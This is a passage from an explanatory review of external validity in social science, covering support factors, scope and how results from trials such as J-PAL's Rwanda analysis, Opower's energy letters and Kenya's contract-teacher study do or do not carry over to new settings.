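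Cartwright recommends two kinds of search that might have caught this, which Hortal calls horizontal and vertical in *Evidence-based policies, nudge theory and Nancy Cartwright*. A horizontal search looks for support factors by asking how the programme worked in the original place and what else had to be there. In Tamil Nadu, these would include the mother's control of food. A vertical search looks for the causal principle behind the programme. "Teaching mothers improves their children's nutrition" was true in Tamil Nadu, but a better candidate is "teaching whoever controls a child's food improves the child's nutrition". The failure in Bangladesh does not count against the better principle, which also suggests whom to teach.

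The explanation is plausible, but the comparison alone is weak evidence for it, because the two programmes differed in more than the position of mothers-in-law. Heaver attributes the success in Tamil Nadu partly to intensive analysis before the programme was designed, strong commitment and good design at field level. A copied programme may have lacked all three. Both explanations could be true, since careful preparation in Bangladesh might have revealed who controlled the food. To separate them, a researcher could compare Bangladeshi households where the mother controls the food with those where she doesn't, or teach mothers-in-law in some villages and not in others.

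### Splitting a claim into steps

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster set out a way to look for missing factors before a programme starts, in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle*. It comes from their work at J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. They ask four questions:

1. What chain of reasoning lies behind the programme?
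2. Do the local conditions that it assumes hold?
3. How strong is the evidence that people will change their behaviour as it requires?
4. Can somebody deliver the programme well in this place?

Questions about conditions and delivery need local information. Evidence about behaviour can come from anywhere.

Their main example began in 2013, when the president of Rwanda asked J-PAL for lessons from other African countries. One candidate was a Kenyan programme that warned teenagers about HIV among older men. Bates (2017) describes the design in lecture slides also titled *The Generalizability Puzzle*. Researchers chose 71 of 328 schools at random. Staff visited eighth-grade classes there, showed a ten-minute video, gave HIV figures by age and sex, and led a half-hour discussion of sex between generations. Over the next 12 months, the number of girls who became pregnant by an older man fell by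 more than 60 per cent.

The reasoning behind the programme is that an older man can better support a girl who becomes pregnant, but is also more likely to have HIV. If she doesn't know about the higher likelihood of HIV, she underestimates the risk, and telling her may change her mind. This assumes that relationships between girls and older men are common, that older men are more likely to have HIV, and that girls don't know this. Public data suggested that the relationships and the difference in infection rates also existed in Rwanda, but there were no data on what girls believed, so a team spent two weeks collecting some.

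Most of the girls already knew that older men were more likely to be infected, but many overestimated the overall risk. In a survey, 42 per cent of students thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV. The true figure for men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the Kenyan district. Accurate figures might therefore have made unprotected sex seem safer and led to more of it. J-PAL advised against the programme, although Bates and Glennerster admit that they know little about exactly why it worked so well in Kenya and cannot rule out that it would have worked in Rwanda.

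With the claim split into steps, a short survey was enough to reject the programme without a second trial. Accepting a programme is harder because every step has to hold. If each of four steps has a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

### How abstract a claim should be

Glennerster also helped to evaluate a vaccination programme in rural India. Seva Mandir, a non-profit organisation, held regular mobile immunisation camps. At randomly chosen camps, it gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates when their child completed the schedule. In communities around the camps with gifts, 39 per cent of children were fully immunised, against 6 per cent in the control communities. The gap reflects both the reliable camps and the gifts.

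The lesson "A kilogram of lentils at each visit increases full immunisation" is too narrow to apply widely, because in many places parents don't particularly want lentils. "Incentives improve people's health" is broad enough to apply anywhere, but it is false. No gift will get a child vaccinated at a clinic that has run out of vaccine, and a small one is unlikely to persuade parents who strongly oppose vaccination.

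A more useful version, between these two, is that a small reward that parents value will lead more of them to finish the vaccine schedule in places where they can get vaccines and do not object to them, but often stop partway. This version includes the support factors, which can be checked in a new place, and leaves the kind of reward open. In the Indian study, 78 per cent of children received at least one vaccine even without incentives, so the main obstacle was finishing the schedule. Bates and Glennerster found a similar pattern in Sierra Leone, in Karachi in Pakistan and in the Indian state of Haryana: most children started the schedule, but many dropped out. Electronic payments looked practical as a reward in Karachi and Haryana, and fortified food in Sierra Leone.

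A more abstract explanation draws on more evidence, but it also covers more cases that nobody has tested. Bates and Glennerster support the vaccination claim with more than half a dozen randomised evaluations, covering six preventive health products in five countries, in which small price cuts sharply increased demand. To apply these results to lentils, one has to assume that a gift works like a further price cut. The more abstract description introduces this extra assumption, though it is a reasonable one.

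An abstract principle, such as teaching children at their actual level, can also connect studies that look unrelated. In Kenya, new textbooks helped only the pupils who were already at the top of the class, whereas grouping pupils by level helped all of them. In India, volunteers who taught children at their level helped them catch up quickly. Researchers in Chicago drew on both sets of findings when they designed a tutoring programme for high-school boys who were years behind, and a randomised evaluation found large improvements in mathematics. The researchers also had evidence on intensive tutoring in Texas, so Chicago is not a clean test of whether lessons from Kenya and India carry over. But averaging all studies of textbooks, or all studies of tutoring, would not have revealed the principle.

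Bates and Glennerster add that if clinics in Sierra Leone cannot distribute the food, only the implementation will have failed, and the Indian result may still generalise. This is right about how parents respond to rewards, but it is less help to a health minister who wants to know whether the programme will get children vaccinated. It also makes it easy to protect a favourite theory, since almost any failure can be blamed on delivery. A researcher can avoid this by stating in advance what would count as adequate delivery.

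### When a programme grows

A trial usually treats too few people to have much effect on the wider economy. Economists call an analysis partial equilibrium if it holds prices, wages and institutions fixed, and general equilibrium if it lets them change. A mechanism that works in a trial can have a different effect once a programme is large enough to change prices, wages or institutions.

Suppose a course trains people to repair air conditioners. In a small trial, graduates earn 110 a week and everyone else earns 100, so the effect is 10. The government then trains half of the workforce. With so many repairers competing, graduates earn 104, and the untrained lose business and earn 98. A comparison of the two groups still shows a gain of 6, but average earnings are now 0.5 × 104 + 0.5 × 98 = 101, only 1 more than with no programme. The course still teaches people to repair air conditioners,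 but its value depended on a shortage of repairers that the programme removed.

Institutions can change as well. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, quotes Steel's account of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, landowners and poor labourers both benefited. But the first crop had to be harvested quickly enough to plant the second, and landowners found that rented combine harvesters suited this better than hired hands. Labourers' wages declined, as did the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that richer farmers had used to secure workers. Steel calls this a structure-altering intervention. Even someone who understood the village perfectly before the project could have predicted its effects wrongly, because the project changed the relationships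 on which the prediction depended. This happened within a single village, so the warning applies to any programme that gives people time and reason to reorganise around it.

Findley and colleagues also see a risk in making a model too broad. A model that tries to include every response of wages and institutions covers more of the M-STOUT dimensions, but it may apply the mechanism to cases where it doesn't operate.

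### What it means for a mechanism to carry over

The model utility criterion does not specify whether a mechanism "carries over" means that the same process occurs elsewhere, that its effect has the same direction, or that its effect has the same size. In *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, Slough and Tyson (2024) separate these meanings by defining external validity as a relation between the effects that one mechanism produces in different settings.

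They start from the point that a mechanism has no single true effect. The number a researcher gets depends on the setting *θ*, on the contrast *c* (which treatment she compares with which alternative), and on the measurement strategy *m*. Write *τ*(*m*, *c* | *θ*) for the effect, and suppose that every study summarises it in the same way, for instance as an average. A mechanism has exact external validity from setting *θ* to setting *θ*′ if

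*τ*(*m*, *c* | *θ*) = *τ*(*m*, *c* | *θ*′)

for almost every measurement strategy and contrast. It has sign-congruent external validity if the two effects only have to share a sign.

Slough and Tyson illustrate the difference with voters who hear good news about a politician in office. Let *q* be the share of politicians who are good and *p* the probability that the news is accurate. By Bayes' rule, good news raises a voter's belief that the politician is good by

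*q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1) / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

If *p* is 0.8, the belief rises by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80, where half of politicians are good. Where nine in ten are good, it rises by only about 0.07, because voters already thought the politician was probably good. Voters reason the same way in both places, and good news helps the politician in both. The mechanism therefore has sign-congruent external validity but not exact external validity.

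Two results may also differ because of the studies rather than the settings. If 10 per cent of voters in one country and 60 per cent in another have already heard the news, a campaign that reaches everybody informs 90 per cent of voters in the first country and 40 per cent in the second. The contrasts differ, so the effects would differ even if the voters were otherwise identical. Slough and Tyson call studies harmonised if they share a contrast and a measurement strategy. A difference in effects can be attributed to the settings only if the studies are harmonised.

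They apply this to two experiments on voter information. In Mexico, good news about the party in power raised its vote by 3.7 percentage points, an effect distinguishable from zero. In Brazil, good news about incumbent mayors raised their vote by 0.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. A direct test of the difference between the two estimates gives a *p*-value of 0.318, so the data do not show that the effects differ, although many researchers would conclude from the separate results that the finding had failed to generalise. The data do not show that the effects are the same either, because both estimates are imprecise and the outcomes were not identical.

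Under these definitions, a mechanism can generalise even if the effect changes direction. Girls in Kenya and Rwanda may weigh the risk of HIV in the same way, yet accurate information could make one group more cautious and the other less cautious. Someone who says that the mechanism generalises still has to say whether she expects the effect to have the same size, the same sign or neither.

Slough and Tyson's concept of external validity is narrower than that of Findley and colleagues. They treat an inference from a random sample of New York University students to all students there as ordinary sampling, and external validity arises only when the inference extends to another university. They also call it a category error to ask whether a finding has external validity on the basis of a single study. They are right that the Kenyan data could not have revealed what Rwandan girls believed. But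 the Rwandan government had to decide before there was a second effect to compare with the first. The definitions make the government's question precise, but it still needed a model to work out a likely answer.

### The extrapolator's circle

Any such model has a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains it with a causal chain. Suppose that *X* causes *Y* in the sample through *Z*. To conclude that *X* also causes *Y* in the target, we seem to need to know that *X* leads to *Z* there and that *Z* leads to *Y*. But if we knew both, we would already know that *X* causes *Y* in the target and wouldn't need the original study.

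Even if the same causal chain operates in the sample and the target, that may not be enough to predict the effect in the target. Khosrowi considers a variable *W* that changes the effect of *X* on *Y*, so that the effect of one more unit of *X* is *b* + *gW*. Let *X* be schooling, *Y* test performance and *W* extra lessons. With *b* = 2 and *g* = 1, the effect is 5 in a sample where *W* is 3. A researcher who finds that *W* is 1 in the target, and assumes that *b* and *g* are the same there, will predict an effect of 3. But if pupils there look down on classmates who need extra lessons, *g* might be −1, and the true effect would be 1. The surest way to find *g* in the target is to run an experiment there, which would also measure the effect she wanted to predict.

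Steel replies that we can compare the sample and the target at a few well-chosen stages without knowing the whole chain in the target, a method he calls comparative process tracing. His example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. Mice detoxified it very effectively at a late stage, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed a type of mutation found in exposed rats. The rat was therefore a better guide to humans than the mouse.

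The method relies on bottlenecks, late stages that any effect must pass through. If the poison affects the bottleneck in humans as it does in rats, earlier differences between the species have not blocked its influence, and researchers do not need to examine each difference.

This answers the circle in its strict form, because partial knowledge of the target can be informative when combined with fuller knowledge of the model. Khosrowi notes, though, that Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers avoided the circle. The approach helps much less with policy. As Khosrowi points out, people in the aflatoxin case had already eaten the poison and already had the cancer, and the task was to connect the two, whereas a government considering a new programme wants to predict something that has not yet happened. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one country, provided people hang them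 over their beds instead of fishing with them. In a country where nobody has ever had a net, there are no data on how people use them, so there is no late stage to compare.

Khosrowi suggests other kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a free net. The answers may be wrong, because people overestimate their own diligence or say what will get them the net, but they are better than hoping that the two countries are alike.

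The Rwandan survey suggests that the circle is most serious when researchers need to know how people will respond to a programme. A survey could measure what girls already believed about HIV without intervening, but not how they would respond to new information. Researchers can therefore often check support factors directly, but to predict the response they have to rely on evidence from other places and some reason to think that people in the target population will react in a similar way. This falls short of proof and rarely gives the size of the effect, but it can be enough to choose between programmes.

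### When a model fails

A model fails this criterion if someone in the target population could not use it to work out whether to expect the effect there. A bare estimate fails, however precise, because it contains nothing to check. A mechanism with no stated support factors also fails. For example, "education improves nutrition" would have given the World Bank no reason to ask who controls the food. A claim about lentils fails because it covers too little, and a claim about incentives in general fails because known cases contradict it. A model can also meet the criterion for a trial but fail it for a national programme, if it assumes fixed wages or customs that the programme will change.

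A model can be useful even when it leads to the conclusion that a result will not carry over. The account of the Kenyan programme was useful in Rwanda because it identified a belief that girls had to lack for the programme to work, and a two-week survey found that most girls there already held it.

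## Scope plausibility: whether the sample matches the target

The Rwandan survey could be short because the researchers knew which belief to ask about. Usually a sample and a target differ in many ways, and someone has to decide which differences matter and whether the sample allows for them. Scope plausibility is the standard for judging those decisions. Findley and colleagues divide it into four components: researchers should name their populations in advance, state how the mechanism depends on context, sample at random or as if at random where they can, and use theory to choose samples where they cannot.

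### Naming the population first

For every dimension except the mechanism, a researcher needs to name a theoretical population, which her claim is about, and an accessible population, which she can sample. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which the two differed greatly. The Kenyan government planned to pay schools across the country to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts, so the theoretical population was roughly 20,000 primary schools. The organisations running the trial picked 14 districts, partly based on where a charity had its offices. The researchers then excluded schools with fewer pupils per teacher than the median and drew 192 of the rest at random. The accessible population was therefore the more crowded schools in those districts, and the sampled schools were larger and had lower exam results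 than the average Kenyan primary school.

The trial can differ from its target in outcomes and time as well as in units, which here are schools. The trial measured outcomes with tests in English and mathematics, but a ministry may care about learning in general. It lasted 17 months from June 2010, and a national policy would run for years. Findley and colleagues observe that researchers who state limits to their claims usually do so for units, sometimes for settings, and rarely for anything else.

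They also object to the common practice of choosing the theoretical population after seeing the results. Suppose a researcher claims that village councils raise trust in rural Africa, but finds that they do in Liberia and not in Guinea. She then says she meant only countries recovering from civil war. When the councils fail in one of those too, she adds that they need strong local chiefs. If she can keep doing this, her population becomes the set of places where councils raise trust, and her claim is true by definition. No result could refute it, and nobody could use it to predict what would happen in a new place.

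A researcher who chooses her target population after seeing the results is also more likely to report an effect that does not exist. Suppose that a programme has no effect in any of ten regions, and that each region independently has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show one. The chance that at least one region does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and the researcher can then declare that region to be her population.

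A limit discovered afterwards can still be a good hypothesis. Cartwright and Hardie explained the Bangladeshi nutrition programme after it had failed, but their explanation implies that teaching mothers-in-law would have worked better, which a new study could disprove. The researcher with the councils could likewise use villages she has not yet visited to test her point about chiefs.

### Stating what the mechanism depends on

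A statement of scope should include the circumstances that the mechanism depends on (its support factors) and those that make no difference. For example, a researcher might write that the Liberian councils build trust only where most households can attend the meetings, and that village size is irrelevant. A reader in Guinea could then check attendance and ignore village size. Findley and colleagues want researchers to state explicitly which circumstances are irrelevant. They think it is too restrictive to hold that no process is ever the same in two contexts, but concede that social scientists still have to work out how large an interaction between mechanism and context must be before it matters.

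These interactions also limit what random sampling can do. A random sample of Liberian villages in 2000 represents the country's villages in that year, even on characteristics that nobody measured. But all of those villages had the same national government. If councils build trust only under that kind of government, researchers can't learn this from any sample of those villages, however large.

### Four conditions for carrying a result over

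Egami and Hartman express such concerns as four assumptions, one each for populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. They count time as part of the context. Write *τᵢ*(*T*, *Y*, *c*) for the effect of treatment *T* on outcome *Y* for person *i* in context *c*, and let a prime mark the target's version of each. A randomised study estimates

SATE = average of *τᵢ*(*T*, *Y*, *c*) over the people in the study

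but the reader wants

target effect = average of *τᵢ*(*T*′, *Y*′, *c*′) over the people in the target population

Let *Sᵢ* indicate whether person *i* is in the study, and let *Xᵢ* be that person's characteristics before the treatment. Let *K* be the context moderators, which are features of a context that change how well the treatment works. In the table, *E* is an average over the people in the study, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

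| Dimension | Condition in words | Condition in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those in the study and those outside it respond alike | *τᵢ*(*T*, *Y*, *c*) ⊥ *Sᵢ*, given *Xᵢ* |
| Treatments | The treatment in the study and the target treatment have the same average effect | *E*[*τᵢ*(*T*, *Y*, *c*)] = *E*[*τᵢ*(*T*′, *Y*, *c*)] |
| Outcomes | The treatment has the same average effect on the outcome in the study and on the target outcome | *E*[*τᵢ*(*T*, *Y*, *c*)] = *E*[*τᵢ*(*T*, *Y*′, *c*)] |
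| Contexts | The same person would respond alike in both contexts if the context moderators were the same | *τᵢ*(*T*, *Y*, *c*) = *τᵢ*(*T*, *Y*, *c*′), when *K* is the same in both |

One of their examples is a field experiment that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 2015. Canvassers went door to door and talked to voters for about ten minutes. They encouraged some voters, chosen at random, to take the perspective of transgender people, and had a placebo conversation with the others. The treatment substantially reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted three months.

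Everybody in the experiment was a registered voter who had answered an earlier survey. People who answer surveys may also be easier to persuade, perhaps because they are more curious. If curiosity affects both who answered the survey and how people responded to the canvassers, and the researchers have not measured it, the condition for populations fails. The condition would hold if curiosity affected only one of these.

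The condition for treatments could fail if another organisation copied the programme with less able canvassers. The condition for outcomes could fail if the target outcome were prejudice after two years. Egami and Hartman point out that construct validity does not guarantee that this condition holds, because the same outcome measured after one year and after two may represent the same concept but show very different effects.

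To apply the result to New York in 2020, a researcher might assume that the two contexts differ in only one relevant way, the number of transgender people living near each voter, and adjust for it. No form of randomisation can make this assumption true, so she has to defend it with knowledge of both places. The treatment must also not change this moderator, which is plausible because a doorstep conversation is unlikely to affect who lives nearby.

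Each condition in the table changes one dimension and keeps the others as they were in the study. Because dimensions can interact, as the year and the measure did in the Liberian example, all four conditions could hold separately and the conclusion could still be wrong. Someone who changes several dimensions at once needs the conditions to hold for the combination.

### Telling a population problem from a context problem

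Egami and Hartman classify a variable by whether it varies within the study. If it does, it presents a population problem, and if it doesn't, it presents a context problem. Their example is a campaign to get people to vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the campaign raises turnout by 2 percentage points in safe districts, where one party is sure to win, and by 6 points in competitive ones.

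An experiment in one safe Florida district gives an estimate of 2 points. A campaigner in a competitive district has no data on how voters like hers respond, and recruiting more voters in the safe district would not provide any. For her, the difference in competitiveness is a context problem, even though both districts are in Florida.

Now suppose that the experiment covers the whole of Florida, where half the districts are competitive. The average effect is 4 points. If only a quarter of districts in New York are competitive, the researcher can predict the effect there:

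0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3

Competitiveness is now a population problem, because the researcher has observed both competitive and uncompetitive districts and only their proportions differ between the sample and New York. Under the subset test, the claim is still one of transportability, since no voter in New York took part.

Which kind of problem a variable poses therefore depends on the design, and a researcher who suspects in advance that competitiveness matters can include both competitive and uncompetitive districts. But the test applies to one variable at a time. Every district in the Florida experiment has the same state election law, so election law remains a context problem. The prediction of 3 points assumes that a competitive district in New York responds like one in Florida, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether it does.

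### Random and as-if random samples

Random sampling is the benchmark because it makes a sample resemble its population, on average, in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. Findley and colleagues argue that it has become much easier, though researchers often dismiss it as impractical. They note that researchers have drawn samples using census records, polling stations and Google Earth street maps. A researcher who did not control the selection can argue that it was as-if random, as in natural experiments, but she has to explain what made it so. Otherwise, she can reweight the sample to correct for differences she has measured.

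A random sample can also become unrepresentative after it is drawn, for example if an analyst drops everyone with a missing answer and those people differ from the rest. Refusals can bias a sample more when the units are whole organisations. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, describes the evaluation of job training under a 1982 American law. The evaluators had hoped to choose training sites at random within 20 groups defined by size, region and a measure of quality, but only 16 of the 200 sites they approached agreed to take part.

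### Ten energy trials and the next 101

Allcott measured how much this kind of selection can matter. Opower, an American company, works with electricity utilities to send households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gives tips for saving energy. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of the letters had covered 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

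To apply the result of one site to another, a researcher has to assume that similar households respond alike at both. With many sites she can assume something weaker:

*E*[*τₛ*(*x*) | *Dₛ* = 1] = *E*[*τₛ*(*x*) | *Dₛ* = 0]

Here *τₛ*(*x*) is the average effect at site *s* on households with characteristics *x*, and *Dₛ* is 1 for sites in the sample and 0 for the others. The effect can differ from site to site as long as the differences average out. This makes it attractive to replicate a trial in many places, but the approach depends on the early sites being comparable to a random selection of all the sites.

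Allcott studied letters intended to reduce household electricity use, using data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the letters' average effect in their first year at the next 101. The first ten sites were spread across the country, and the predictions were adjusted for characteristics such as income and past electricity use. The predicted savings were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, when press reports at the time put the saving at around 2 per cent. In a national programme, an error of that size would be worth between 560 and 920 million dollars of electricity.

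Part of the explanation is that utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were keener to adopt the programme, and their customers also responded more to it. Utilities often began with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to save, then moved on to the rest. For-profit utilities tended to join later and saw smaller effects, perhaps because their customers took less notice of what the utilities sent. The letters were much the same everywhere, so differences in the treatment are an unlikely explanation.

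It made sense to start with the most responsive customers, but as a result ten sound trials gave a consistent figure that was too high for the places that came next. Allcott doubts that even all 111 trials would give an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because the sites also differed in ways missing from the data.

In medicine, the hospitals in a trial may differ from those that later use the treatment. In the 1990s, two large trials of surgery on clogged neck arteries accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials found the operation relatively effective, its use nearly doubled, although death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

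For Opower, randomised trials at other sites were a better guide to the effect at a given site than a non-experimental estimate from that site. In this one case, the external bias of the trials was large, but the internal bias of the non-experimental estimate was worse. Allcott does not conclude that researchers should give up randomised trials for studies that are easier to run in a wider range of places.

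### The same contract under two employers

The Kenyan trial tested whether a result would hold if a different organisation ran the programme. Earlier trials in several countries had found that contract teachers, whose jobs in principle depend on performance, raised test scores at low cost. Charities can run such programmes in a few schools, but only a government can run one nationally.

The districts and schools in the opening example come from a study by Bold and colleagues, who randomly divided the 192 schools into three groups of 64. One group received no extra teacher. The second hired a contract teacher under the management of World Vision Kenya, part of an international charity, and the third hired one under the Ministry of Education. The contracts were identical, and the same team tested pupils in every group. An extra contract teacher raised scores by about 0.18 standard deviations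 under the charity, but the effect under the ministry was significantly smaller and indistinguishable from zero.

Recorded differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues suggest political and administrative causes instead. During the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, and in September 2011 the government agreed. Teachers working for the government therefore had reason to doubt that their jobs depended on how well they taught. They also waited longer for their salaries, and longer delays were associated with smaller gains in scores.

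These explanations are more tentative than the gap itself. However, pupils in the government's schools happened to have higher scores before the trial, and the estimate for those schools depends on whether the analysis adjusts for this difference, as the preferred analysis does.

If only the charity had run the trial, the employer would have been the same in every school, and no analysis of those schools could have shown that it mattered. The researchers could study the employer's effect because they assigned the employer at random. The trial does not show that governments always fail where charities succeed, and Bold and colleagues cite large deworming campaigns as a counterexample. The effect of a pill may depend less than a teacher's work on what staff expect from their employer.

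### Why convenience samples sometimes match

Political scientists often run survey experiments on convenience samples, which are made up of people who are easy to recruit, such as students or people who do small paid tasks online. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared such experiments with versions using nationally representative samples. Egami and Hartman cite this work as evidence that, for some questions, the two kinds of sample give similar estimates even though the people in them differ considerably, and attribute the match to treatments that affected most people in much the same way.

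This fits the formula for sample selection bias, which gives zero when the average effect is the same inside and outside the sample. In the energy trials, the effect was larger at the sampled sites because the factors that brought a site into the programme early also made its customers more responsive.

The Kenyan result concerns the effect of a different employer, which comparing the two versions of a survey experiment could not have revealed. Both versions can show people the same text, in the same country and at about the same time, so little differs except who takes part. All three findings can therefore be true, and none of them shows whether convenience samples are trustworthy in general. Findley and colleagues add that the reassuring comparisons come largely from the United States, and that researchers know little about who volunteers for studies elsewhere.

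### Every target is in the future

By the time anyone uses a result, the conditions that produced it are in the past. The political scientist Kevin Munger calls the resulting problem temporal validity. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, set out his argument in a later article as three claims that cannot all be reconciled with prediction:

1. External validity requires knowledge of the target.
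2. The target context for a prediction is in the future.
3. We cannot have knowledge of the future.

Standard methods for carrying a result from one place to another require overlap, meaning that the study must include examples of every kind of person and circumstance in the target. *Knowledge Decays*, Munger's earlier manuscript, argues that the future always brings circumstances with no past examples. For instance, government censorship kept the media favourable to a regime until enough people had phones with cameras and internet access. Access to such phones did not vary in the older studies because nobody had one, so it was a context problem that researchers could not have listed without knowing the phones were coming. Munger also borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns from long experience to expect food when the farmer visits, but one day he comes to kill it.

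How much this matters depends on how fast the subject changes. Munger describes a study in which Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii used 166 censuses from different countries and years to examine how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. Models based on more than 50 of these censuses could generally predict the effect in others without bias. But a strictly enforced two-child limit would reduce the effect to zero, and models based on earlier censuses would not predict that.

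Social media, at the other extreme, can change before a study is published. In 2020 researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. By the time they published the results in 2023, Instagram had moved to a much more algorithmic feed under pressure from TikTok. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, calls the Instagram study "already historical".

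Jang and colleagues think that Munger is too pessimistic. They argue that every causal inference needs assumptions, including those from randomised trials, and that some assumptions about the future are easy to accept. We expect a light switch to work tomorrow because we understand the mechanism and know that it does not usually change. Social change can often be explained too, because much of it consists of people adapting to incentives. When authorities published death rates for surgery, hospitals had a reason to prefer healthier patients, and this is believed to have left sicker patients worse off. Someone who had studied the hospitals' incentives might have predicted this.

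The third claim in Munger's argument is too strong if it means that we know nothing about the future, since we could then not rely on the light switch. If it means only that we cannot be certain, it is true but does not rule out prediction. Munger says that some knowledge must carry over and that theory is the best guide to new conditions. The remaining disagreement is about how often such theories are good enough, and the answer will vary from light switches to Instagram. His argument does establish that a larger sample from the past cannot replace a reason for thinking that the relevant conditions will last.

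### When a single case supports a wide claim

Researchers can also choose cases deliberately, for example by holding some dimensions fixed to see the effect of others. The Metaketa Initiative, a set of coordinated field experiments organised by EGAP, used a common treatment and outcome while varying the units and, to some extent, the settings. If everything had varied at once, researchers could not have told which difference caused the results to differ.

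Another approach is to pick a least-likely case, where theory gives the most reason to expect the treatment to fail. Findley and colleagues suggest that a result found there should hold in a much larger set of cases. Let *z* measure how favourable a place is to the treatment, and suppose the effect *τ*(*z*) never shrinks as *z* rises. If the effect is positive at the lowest value of *z*, it must be positive at every other value.

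For Opower, a least-likely site would be one where a for-profit utility serves households that use little electricity and care little about the environment. If the letters reduced electricity use there, they would probably reduce it at almost any American utility. The first ten sites were closer to the opposite extreme, so their success was much weaker evidence about the rest. Even success at a least-likely site would show only that the letters save some electricity elsewhere, not how much. The savings at that site would probably be smaller than at others.

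An argument from a least-likely case is only as good as the ranking of cases. Villages with very little trust might be the hardest place for a council to succeed, because residents will be suspicious of it, or the easiest, because trust there has the most room to grow. If researchers can't tell from theory which is right, success in such a village does not support a wide claim. The ranking also has to cover every factor that matters, since a site could be the least likely to succeed given its customers' politics but the most likely given its climate. The researcher has to rank the cases before seeing the results, or she could call any case that succeeded the least likely.

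If the letters had no effect at the site where they were least likely to work, that would be weak evidence about other utilities, because theory had already predicted difficulty there. A failure under the most favourable conditions would be much stronger evidence against the claim that the letters work.

### Choosing what nobody can sample at random

A sceptic might object that random sampling is an impossible standard for most of M-STOUT. Researchers can randomly sample villages from a list, but there is no list of every possible aid programme or measure of trust, and they cannot sample future years.

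Findley and colleagues agree that researchers cannot select treatments and outcomes at random, and reply that researchers have to use theory to choose them. A random draw would often be the wrong method even if there were a list to draw from. A researcher who wants to know whether village councils build trust would learn little from a randomly drawn aid project, which might be a port. She needs a programme that matches the concept in her claim, and a measure that matches what she means by trust. Critics of current practice object that researchers usually take whatever treatment or measure is convenient and then describe it by the broader concept.

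Random sampling is more feasible in some cases than in others. Psychologists studying overconfidence, for example, drew their questions at random. Researchers who can't sample years at random can still use data from more than one. Munger cites Rosenzweig and Udry, who found that several well-known studies used data from a single year with above-average rain, which made the effects look larger than they usually would be.

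A treatment chosen by theory represents the wider concept only if the theory is right about which programmes belong together. Random sampling doesn't require the researcher to understand the population in this way. As a partial remedy, Egami and Hartman recommend deliberately including several versions of the treatment and outcome. For example, a study could include two kinds of village council and use both a survey question and a trust game. If the results differed between versions, the researcher would know that her concept was too broad.

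## Specification credibility: whether the methods support the wider claim

Specification credibility is the criterion for judging the step from a researcher's data to a claim about somewhere else. That step can fail even if she has a good account of why village councils build trust and has chosen her villages sensibly. Findley and colleagues ask for four things: a wider claim that could turn out to be false, assumptions the researcher can defend, an estimate that still describes the population of interest, and theory to guide any attempt to combine studies.

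### A claim that could turn out to be false

Naming a population in advance specifies where a claim applies, but to make the claim falsifiable, the researcher also has to say what result there would count against it. No result in Guinea would contradict the claim that "the Liberian finding should be relevant to Guinea." A falsifiable version would be "In Guinean villages where most households can attend the meetings, councils will raise trust by at least 0.10 standard deviations," because a smaller effect would contradict it.

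A test has to be precise enough to show that a false claim is false. Suppose that councils have no effect in Guinea and that a trial there gives an estimate of zero. If the trial is small and the standard error is 0.10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.20, and the result is still consistent with the claim. If a larger trial has a standard error of 0.03, the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.06, and the result contradicts the claim.

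Findley and colleagues regard each test as one instance of a mechanism at work, and want researchers to describe the distribution of such instances instead of asking whether an estimate from one place holds in another. This makes claims harder to refute, because a mechanism can operate and still produce an effect of almost any size. One remedy is to predict the intermediate steps as well. If the Liberian councils worked by giving women a say, women in Guinea should start speaking at meetings. If trust rises there while the women stay silent, the claim about the mechanism is false.

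### Whom an estimate describes

Most researchers would like to estimate the average effect in their sample and then extend it to a wider population. Often, though, their estimate applies to a different group of people, because people ignore the treatment, leave the study or are comparable only at one particular point. The estimate may still be sound for that group.

Take non-compliance. A programme invites randomly chosen households to council meetings. Of those it invites, 40 per cent attend, and nobody attends without an invitation. Trust is 0.10 higher on average among the invited households than among the others. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being invited whether or not one goes. If the invitation matters only by getting people to attend, the whole difference comes from the 40 per cent who did:

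effect among compliers = effect of invitation on trust ÷ effect of invitation on attendance = 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25

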